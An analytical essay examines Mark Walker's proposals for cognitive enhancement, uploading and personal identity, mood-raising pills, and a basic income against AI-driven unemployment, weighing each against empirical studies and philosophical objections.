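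Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, describes two experiments that he says scientists could already attempt. The first would graft neurons from a fetus into a healthy adult's neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for many higher mental functions. He models it on a trial in which Thomas Freeman and colleagues grafted fetal tissue into the brains of seven patients with Huntington's disease, a fatal neurological illness. The researchers reported at least short-term benefits. One patient died of an unrelated cause 18 months after surgery, and the autopsy showed that the graft had connected with the surrounding brain, with no sign of immune rejection.

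Later evidence was discouraging. Cicchetti and colleagues (2009), including Freeman, examined the brains of three patients about ten years after they received grafts of this kind. Two had shown only marginal, temporary improvement. The patients' own neurons had connected with the grafts, as Walker would have hoped, but the grafted cells were degenerating faster than the patients' own, and inflammatory cells were attacking them. Grafts might survive better in a healthy brain than in one with Huntington's disease, but a healthy volunteer would have no fatal illness to weigh against the risks of surgery.

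Walker's other evidence comes from blind people, who process speech faster than sighted people and use parts of the visual cortex to read Braille. He infers that the neocortex could also use additional neurons. But blind people's brains are reusing idle tissue, which is different from adding tissue to a brain where all of it is already in use. An adult skull also has little room for more tissue.

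The second experiment would alter the genes that control brain growth in a human embryo. This goes much further than embryo selection, which only chooses among variants the parents already carry. Researchers had produced frog embryos with an enlarged midbrain and forebrain by increasing the activity of a single gene, X-Otx2, and Walker mentions another gene, Emx1, that might enlarge the neocortex alone. None of this shows that a bigger brain makes a frog more intelligent. In 2002 Walker had suggested engineering a rat with a brain twice the normal size and observing its intelligence, which would be a much better place to start.

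Walker concedes that the human subjects of either experiment might end up no more intelligent than other people, or even less intelligent. Perhaps humans are already at the limit of biological intelligence, and a larger brain would only get in the way. He answers that even a very small chance of creating a vastly superior mind "should make us sit up and take notice". That is a good reason to think about the experiments, but anyone deciding whether to carry them out must also consider the people who would be harmed in the more likely outcomes.

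The 2002 essay named computers as another route to better thinkers, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that machines would equal or surpass human intelligence by about 2040. By 2026 the major gains in problem-solving had come from AI systems rather than enhanced people. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November of that year Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

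### Whether the volunteer would still be there

Walker thinks experiments in making posthumans should begin with adults because they, unlike embryos, can consent to the risk. He then considers an objection to this distinction. Aristotle said that we cannot wish for a friend to become a god, since the friend would no longer exist to enjoy it. If becoming posthuman would likewise end Walker's own existence, his right to alter his own body would not cover the change, just as it does not cover altering somebody else's body. He could consent to his own death and to the reuse of his tissue, but the posthuman would be a new person who had consented to nothing. Experimenting on a willing adult would then be morally much like engineering an embryo.

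The objection that a person would not survive enhancement applies only to drastic changes. Someone who gets a nose job is still the same person, but someone whose molecules were rearranged into a giant bacterium would be gone. Walker needs to show that becoming posthuman is more like getting a nose job.

Walker first denies that a person must remain a member of the human species. In his example, a disease slowly destroys your body, and scientists from Mars replace each part, including your neurons, with a device that does the same job. Your friends notice no difference, and it seems natural to say that you are still there. The example is persuasive about species membership, but it leaves out the change that worried Aristotle, because the Martians keep your mind exactly as it was and the purpose of cognitive enhancement is to change it.

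In his second reply, Walker suggests that a person could survive becoming a posthuman if the change happened gradually, over years or decades, as an infant survives growing up. At worst, he says, the objection would slow enhancement down, because the right to enhance oneself would cover a series of small steps.

Walker's own bacterium example shows that gradual change isn't enough to preserve identity. If surgeons turned a man into a bacterium by removing a few cells a day, he would still be gone at the end. Walker therefore needs to say what has to persist through the change. Memory is a natural candidate, since an enhanced person might remember her earlier life and still care about the people in it, but most of us think we were once infants even though we remember nothing of early infancy. If a continuous living body is what connects us to those infants, then the neural grafts would preserve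 identity quite easily, but it is doubtful whether the Martian replacements would.

Walker also asks whether the change has to be slow. He invents an island people whose babies turn into adults overnight, already knowing their language and culture, and points out that caterpillars become butterflies. It would be odd to tell the islanders that their babies had died. But Aristotle's worry was about losing memories, projects and attachments, and a two-day-old baby has almost none of these to lose, while an adult volunteer has many.

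Consent remains a problem even if the person survives. A volunteer who agrees to the first graft may have no idea what they will want after the fiftieth. People take a similar risk when they marry or have children, so this is no reason to forbid the first graft, but it does suggest asking for consent again before each later one.

### Uploading

Uploading is a harder case because it would happen all at once. A machine would scan a person's brain in molecular detail, destroying it, and a computer in a robot body would run the result. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) assumes that computers can be conscious and that the scan would miss nothing important, and asks only whether the person would survive.

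Walker's answer uses the distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but we can still read the play because the type survives in other tokens. Walker thinks that persons also have both kinds of identity, so that although a particular body (the token) does not survive the scanner, the person's psychology (the type) continues in the robot.

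This gives Walker an answer to the branching problem. A technician could load the same scan into a thousand robots, and since those robots are not identical with one another, they cannot all be identical with the person who was scanned. Walker says that they are a thousand tokens of one type. The New Atlantis reported that Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist philosopher, denies that uploading would preserve identity. Hopkins objects that identity means literal sameness, not exact similarity. Walker asks in return whether he and Hopkins, each with his own copy of *Hamlet*, are reading the same play or two exactly similar plays.

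Walker uses a thought experiment to argue that the survival of the type matters. He asks us to imagine that we will have a stroke tonight that will destroy many of our memories and end our careers. Aliens can make a replica without the faulty arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people he has asked would save the replica, though most would refuse to use a teleporter that destroyed their body just to avoid three weeks of travel. Walker's explanation is that losing the token is bad, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. He stipulates that the choice must be purely selfish, but people may find that hard when they are thinking of a family that would be left with either a healthy parent or a damaged one.

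In another of Walker's thought experiments, we discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body every night. Nobody would conclude that they had been born yesterday, so Walker doubts that survival depends on keeping the same body. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Personal Identity and Uploading by Mark Walker* compares this to learning that our gold jewellery had changed its atomic number while staying yellow, heavy and beautiful. We would keep the jewellery and decide that the number had never been essential to gold. The comparison also shows how little the thought experiment proves, because in reality neither gold's atomic number nor our bodies are replaced overnight.

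Eric Olson's *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* gives what looks like the most damaging argument against Walker's view, although it does not discuss Walker. Olson rejects the idea that a person is a pattern. People think and change, but a pattern is abstract, like the play *Hamlet*, and abstract things do neither. Walker could reply that the pattern's tokens, its individual instances, do the thinking. But then the woman who walks into the scanner is a token, because she is thinking, and by Walker's own account the token is destroyed.

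Olson also imagines kidnappers who scan his brain without harming it, create a computer person from the scan, and let him choose whether they torture him or the computer person. He would choose the computer person, and suspects that if he were completely selfish he would not care about its suffering at all. Walker can explain the preference, since only the man with the original body is both the same token and the same type, but he cannot so easily explain complete indifference. If Olson has no selfish reason to care about the computer person's pain while his body is alive, it is hard to see how destroying his body would give him one. Olson admits he is not very confident about these reactions.

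Olson argues that uploading fails because we are material things, which can replace all their parts over time but not all at once. This view is easier to reconcile with surviving the Martian surgery in Walker's 2008 paper than with surviving the scanner in his 2011 paper.

Enhancement, one of Walker's main reasons for uploading, poses a further problem for the type theory. He says that an uploaded person could add memory and processing power, perhaps on the way to "godhood". But if Shakespeare's successors had added forty acts to *Hamlet*, we would hesitate to call it the same play. The more closely an upload must match the original to be the same person, the less enhancement that person can survive. Walker mentions the difficulty in a note and refers readers to his 2008 paper, where his answer was gradual change. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* makes the related argument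 that wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is more than our physical and psychological characteristics, while the usual argument that we can become posthuman assumes that identity is only a pattern of those characteristics.

### Punishing a copy

Walker also defends his theory by its consequences for the law. Suppose McCoy believes that he would survive replication. He murders Hatfield, then steps into a machine that destroys his body and builds a replica. If the law identifies people by their bodies, McCoy is dead and the replica is a new person who has committed no crime, so people who share McCoy's belief could commit murder without fear of punishment. In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), Walker develops this into a general argument that any account of identity is deeply problematic if it does not allow one person to split into two.

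The example shows that courts should be able to punish the replica, but not that the replica is McCoy. Nekhaev (2023) separates these two questions in *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*. He raises metaphysical objections to treating persons as abstract entities, and proposes borrowing from agency law, under which one party can answer for what another has done. The guilty person then doesn't have to be the person who committed the crime. Kochnev (2023), in *Punish no clone*, adds that the type theory has trouble with artworks and persons that exist over time.

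Backups illustrate the problem. Suppose McCoy has himself scanned on Monday and kills Hatfield on Tuesday, and on Wednesday someone wakes a copy made from the scan. The copy doesn't remember the murder and may never have thought of committing one. If it is the same type as the murderer, Walker's theory seems to make it guilty. If Tuesday's events were enough to create a new type, then people change type too often to survive an ordinary week, let alone achieve the "virtual immortality" that Walker expects backups to provide.

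Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that personal identity is largely a social construct, so whether someone survives a transfer depends partly on whether others keep treating the copy as the same person. That seems right about debts, marriages and driving licences, but it is much less comforting to someone about to be scanned. Philosophers offer at least three incompatible accounts of what survival requires, so by the rule of skeptical-dogmatism Walker should disbelieve his own account, yet he would be risking his life on it if he went through with the transfer.

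Civilization could survive whether or not a person survives becoming posthuman, because a newly created posthuman could design a vaccine as well as one who had once been human. Uploading might also protect against Walker's main danger, because no virus can infect a robot. But it would copy dangerous people as readily as safe ones. In the earlier model, 100,000 people can each end civilization. If a hundred of them each made a thousand copies of themselves, the number of people with that ability would roughly double.

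## The proposals for mood-raising pills and a basic income

Walker has also proposed a drug to lift the mood of healthy people and a regular payment to every adult citizen, neither of which would turn anyone into a new kind of being. He supports both mainly because he thinks they would improve people's lives. "Ship of Fools" lists happiness among the aims of enhancement, but its argument about survival relies on intelligence and virtue.

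### A pill modelled on cheerful people

In *Happy-people-pills for all*, Walker (2011) starts from hyperthymic people, who have a lasting high mood by temperament. His example is a woman who lost her husband to cancer and also lost her job, all within a year. She went to the psychiatrist Richard Friedman for advice about her grieving son. She was sad herself, but still energetic and hopeful, and told Friedman that she had always been "happy for no good reason".

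Walker uses "happiness" narrowly, for positive moods and emotions such as joy, interest and contentment. Most studies put its heritability at around 50%, and some as high as 80%, so he thinks the hyperthymic have won a genetic lottery. He wants a pill that would give other people the same happiness. He calls the general goal of making people happier with drugs "biohappiness".

Walker has two research plans. The cheaper one would test existing antidepressants on people who are not depressed, and he expects it to cost at most $100 million. The other would "reverse engineer" the hyperthymic. Researchers would measure people's moods, take the top 5 or 10%, compare their genes and brain chemistry with everybody else's, and design a drug that imitates the differences. He allows ten years and $10 billion for this.

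For the first plan, Walker relies on a 2009 review by Repantis and colleagues, who found 135 studies of antidepressants in healthy volunteers. Most of the studies were designed to detect side effects. Antidepressants often take several weeks to work, but only 17 of the studies lasted more than two weeks, and only one lasted six weeks, the usual length of a trial in depressed patients. The reviewers did find an improvement in mood that grew over time. Twenty studies reported no adverse effects and 84 reported some, such as nausea and disturbed sleep. Walker also mentions an informal study by the psychiatrist David Healy, which suggested that the drugs could cause suicidal thoughts in healthy people. He concludes that "we simply do not know at this point" whether antidepressants would work for this purpose.

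Later evidence is not encouraging. In 2023 Christelle Langley and colleagues reported an experiment in which 66 healthy volunteers took either the antidepressant escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. Those on the drug responded less to rewards in a learning task, which may help explain why many patients say that antidepressants dull their feelings. The study was small and measured learning rather than happiness, but a weaker response to rewards is nearly the opposite of what Walker hopes for.

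He bases his optimism about the second plan on Alzheimer's research, which he thinks faces similar obstacles. He takes his budget from a 2009 estimate that a billion dollars a year for ten years could conquer the disease by 2020. No cure had been found by then, although the United States was spending more than a billion dollars a year on the research. The plan may also face the same problem as the search for virtue genes. If thousands of genetic variants each affect mood slightly, there may be no short list of differences for a drug to copy. Fifteen years after the article, no drug modelled on hyperthymic people is on the market.

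However, a mood-raising drug does not have to come from genetics. Coffee makes people more alert whether or not alertness is heritable, so Walker's plan for such a drug could succeed even if his other plan failed.

### Whether good moods cause success

The best-known objection to such drugs comes from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens take a drug called soma and live contented, shallow lives. Walker replies that soma sedates people in larger doses and makes them hallucinate in very large ones, whereas his pill would only lift their mood. He also argues that happier people achieve more, so people don't have to choose between happiness and achievement. He imagines Abigail, a gifted mathematician who would be happier running her uncle's tavern. Philosophers disagree about which life would be better for her, but a pill that worked as Walker hopes might let her enjoy mathematics.

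His evidence is a 2005 review by the psychologists Sonja Lyubomirsky, Laura King and Ed Diener, who examined 225 papers. Happiness had an average correlation of 0.27 with success at work, 0.27 with success in relationships and 0.32 with health. The reviewers also looked at studies that measured people's happiness and later checked how well they were doing. They looked, too, at laboratory experiments that improved people's moods and then tested their performance.

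The correlations alone cannot show that happiness causes success, because success also makes people happy, and something else, such as a secure childhood, might produce both. Following people over time helps show which came first, but it does much less to rule out third factors, and Walker says in a footnote that he will simply assume there are none. The experiments deal with both problems, but only for short-lived moods. Together these studies make it quite likely that happiness sometimes contributes to success, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a drug raised somebody's mood for thirty years.

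It is possible to estimate the most that the pill could do at work. Suppose that the whole correlation of 0.27 is causal, and that the pill lifts a person of average mood into the top 5 or 10%, a rise of about 1.3 to 1.6 standard deviations. The expected gain in success is then

0.27 × 1.3 to 0.27 × 1.6

or about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, which would take an average worker to somewhere between the 64th and 67th percentiles. If only half the correlation is causal, the same worker reaches the 57th to 59th. Either would be a good return on a pill that Walker thinks might eventually cost pennies a day.

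Some of this gain would disappear if everyone took the pill. Walker lists getting job interviews among the benefits, but if all the candidates are more cheerful, none of them has an advantage. He compares the pill to one that would make everybody as tall as the tallest 5 to 10%, which has the same problem, since much of the benefit of being tall comes from being taller than other people. Better health and closer friendships would still benefit people if everyone took the pill.

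Walker also mentions a study suggesting that not every gain in happiness goes with better results. He replies that at worst we should aim for the level just below that of the happiest people. That is reasonable, but his second plan takes the happiest people as its model.

### Whether the happiness would be real

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, worried that happiness from a pill would not be fully a person's own. Walker answers that something artificial can still be authentic, meaning that it reflects the person's values. He imagines Suzie, who is naturally hyperthymic but wishes she were gloomier because she admires the painter Edvard Munch and thinks gloom would improve her art. Her good mood is not authentic even though it is natural, but if she took a pill to become gloomy, her gloom would be authentic. This distinction seems right, and it explains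 why slipping a pill into someone's food would be wrong even if it cheered them up.

The Council also warned that "an untroubled soul in a troubling world is a shrunken human being". Walker points to Friedman's visitor, who grieved for her husband and noticed that her son was struggling. He adds that the happiest people in surveys still report negative emotions. So there is little reason to think that hyperthymic people are shrunken. A drug might still have that effect on people who are not hyperthymic, because their brains are different.

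Walker's political argument has the same weakness. He thinks a government with a duty to promote wellbeing should pay for the research, and that even a government with a smaller role has no right to ban the pills, just as it has no right to ban coaching in positive psychology. He sees no reason to expect the pills to produce addicts or "unproductive zombies", since "by definition" they would mimic the biology of people who already exist. But this definition doesn't show that an actual drug would be safe. Some volunteers in the antidepressant studies suffered so badly that they dropped out, and any new compound would need long trials before his argument against a ban could apply to it. The review magazine Choice recommended Walker's 2013 book of the same title to general readers "with reservations".

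### Ten thousand dollars a year

Walker's other proposal, a basic income guarantee, would not change people's biology. In *Free Money for All*, Walker (2015) argues for paying each adult US citizen $10,000 a year, with no work requirement. He expects this to increase happiness and freedom, and to soften the effects of unemployment caused by machines.

The United States has roughly 240 million adult citizens, so the gross cost would be about $2.4 trillion a year. Prices have risen by around 40% since the book came out, so a payment with the same buying power would now be about $14,000, at a gross cost of nearly $3.4 trillion. In *Paying for Basic Income Guarantee*, Walker (2016) answers people who say the country cannot afford the scheme by noting that the federal deficit fell from $1,400 billion in 2009 to $483 billion in 2014. This answer was weak even then, because the original payment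 would cost about five times the 2014 deficit, and by 2025 the deficit had climbed back to about $1.8 trillion.

According to a review by the Citizen's Income Trust, a British group that studies basic income, he would pay for the basic income by introducing a value-added tax (VAT), cutting military spending and replacing American healthcare with a cheaper universal system funded by taxes. The military costs about $1 trillion a year, so even abolishing it would cover less than half of the original $2.4 trillion. Cheaper healthcare would save the country money, but the government would take over bills that employers and private insurers now pay, so it would have to raise taxes before it could spend the savings on anything else.

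Most of the money would therefore have to come from the VAT. American households spend roughly $21 trillion a year, and VATs usually reach only about half of consumption, so the rate would have to be about 23% to raise the whole $2.4 trillion. Many European countries charge about that much, but they spend the revenue on public services rather than returning it as cash.

The gross cost exaggerates the burden because people would receive the payment as well as pay the tax. At 23%, someone who spent about $43,000 a year on taxed goods would pay $10,000 in VAT and break even. Those who spent less would gain, and those who spent more would lose. A different scheme would pay $12,000 to each adult and $6,000 to each child. *How much does UBI cost?*, published by BIEN, an international network of basic income supporters, puts that scheme's net cost at $539 billion a year. The scheme would take back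 half of each extra dollar people earn, so the figure does not apply to Walker's plan. Still, it suggests that a basic income is affordable if voters will accept the taxes, which is far from certain.

### Why automation might be different this time

People have predicted for two hundred years that machines would cause mass unemployment, but so far new jobs have kept appearing. In *BIG and Technological Unemployment*, Walker (2014) argues that human workers contribute muscle and brains to production. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, and people moved to jobs that needed brains. Once machines are better at both in many jobs, it is unclear what work people could move to. According to the Citizen's Income Trust, he adds in the book that if new jobs must always appear, some should have appeared for horses under capitalism after the arrival of the internal combustion engine.

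The comparison with horses is limited because horses could not retrain, vote or start businesses. At the end of the Second World War, 42% of British workers had to leave the armed forces or war production for civilian work, and a government committed to full employment managed the change. McGaughey (2018), in *Will Robots Automate Your Job Away?*, describes the idea that new technology will differ fundamentally from cotton mills and steam engines as a "recent narrative". But the British workers moved into jobs that no machine could yet do, and Walker argues that such jobs may run out.

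The half of his argument about mental work looks much stronger now than in 2014. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports that the software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support roles in 2025 because AI agents had made it more productive. It also cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%.

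Researchers have measured much smaller effects. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew.

This pattern fits the early stages of Walker's forecast, since employers who need fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. It also fits a much milder possibility, that AI changes where young people start their careers. Walker has good reasons to expect trouble, but mass unemployment has not happened yet.

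If it does arrive, paying for a basic income may become harder. Transformer points out that people who lose their jobs to AI and don't find new ones stop paying tax on wages. Walker's VAT would help because it taxes spending wherever the money comes from. But $10,000 would not replace a salary, and Walker calls a basic income a "minimal remedial measure".

*Are Technological Unemployment and a Basic Income Guarantee Inevitable or Desirable?* (Hughes, 2014) introduces the journal issue that contained Walker's paper. It describes another article in the issue, in which Marchant, Stevens and Hennessy discuss remedies for technological unemployment, including cognitive enhancement to keep workers ahead of the machines and therefore employable. Hughes doubts that this would work for most people if the machines' advantage doubles every two years. If Hughes is right, Walker's plan for more intelligent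 humans will not remove the need for the basic income he proposes.

### What people do with the money

Marchant, Stevens and Hennessy reject a basic income, saying it would have a "corrosive effect on the social fabric" and leave people without a meaningful purpose. In *A BIG Future*, Walker (2016) discusses the related objection that it encourages parasitism, and predicts that a basic income will be only a passing phase "as capitalism limps to its death".

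A large American trial gives some idea of how a basic income would affect work. The nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. In 2024 Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that those who received the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less than the others. This is a real loss of work, but few people would call it parasitism. It fits Walker's expectation that people would use their freedom to work a little less. The Citizen's Income Trust thought he was too confident about this, because a basic income could also free people from means-tested benefits, which they lose as they earn more, and so give them a reason to work longer.

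The trial offers weaker support for his claim about happiness. Sarah Miller and colleagues found that the money reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but that these gains had faded by the second. They found no improvement in physical health, although richer people are healthier on average. The correlation between income and health may therefore not mean that money improves health, and the same caution applies to the happiness studies. A permanent payment might do more than a temporary one, since people could plan their lives around it.

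Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, is suspicious of basic income. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) suggests that transhumanists like it because they think most people's endeavours are not worth much, and adds that whoever pays can "cut off the spigot". Her suggestion about motives is a guess, and it fits Walker badly, since he defends the payment as a way to let people choose their own course in life. Her worry about the payer's power is more serious, because people whose labour nobody needs could not strike to protect the payment and would have only their votes.

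### Whether either proposal makes extinction less likely

In his 2011 article, Walker claims that happier people are more cooperative and charitable. He offers this as a benefit to society and as a reply to Fukuyama's fears about changing human nature, but he does not connect the pills with extinction.

He does draw a connection for the basic income. In *Peace, Robots, and Technological Unemployment*, Walker (2016) argues that peace requires redistribution. According to the Citizen's Income Trust, he says at the end of the book that a basic income would reduce destitution caused by technology, and so make people less likely to use technology for terrorism and war. This bears directly on the danger in "Ship of Fools".

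Extreme poverty may well lead to riots and crime, and perhaps to wars, but it is less likely to motivate the people Walker fears, because someone who can engineer a pathogen usually has an education and a salary. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, recruited trained scientists. Walker's payment would also go only to American citizens. Even if it halved the risk from each of the 100,000 dangerous people in the earlier model, the chance of surviving a century would still be below 1%.
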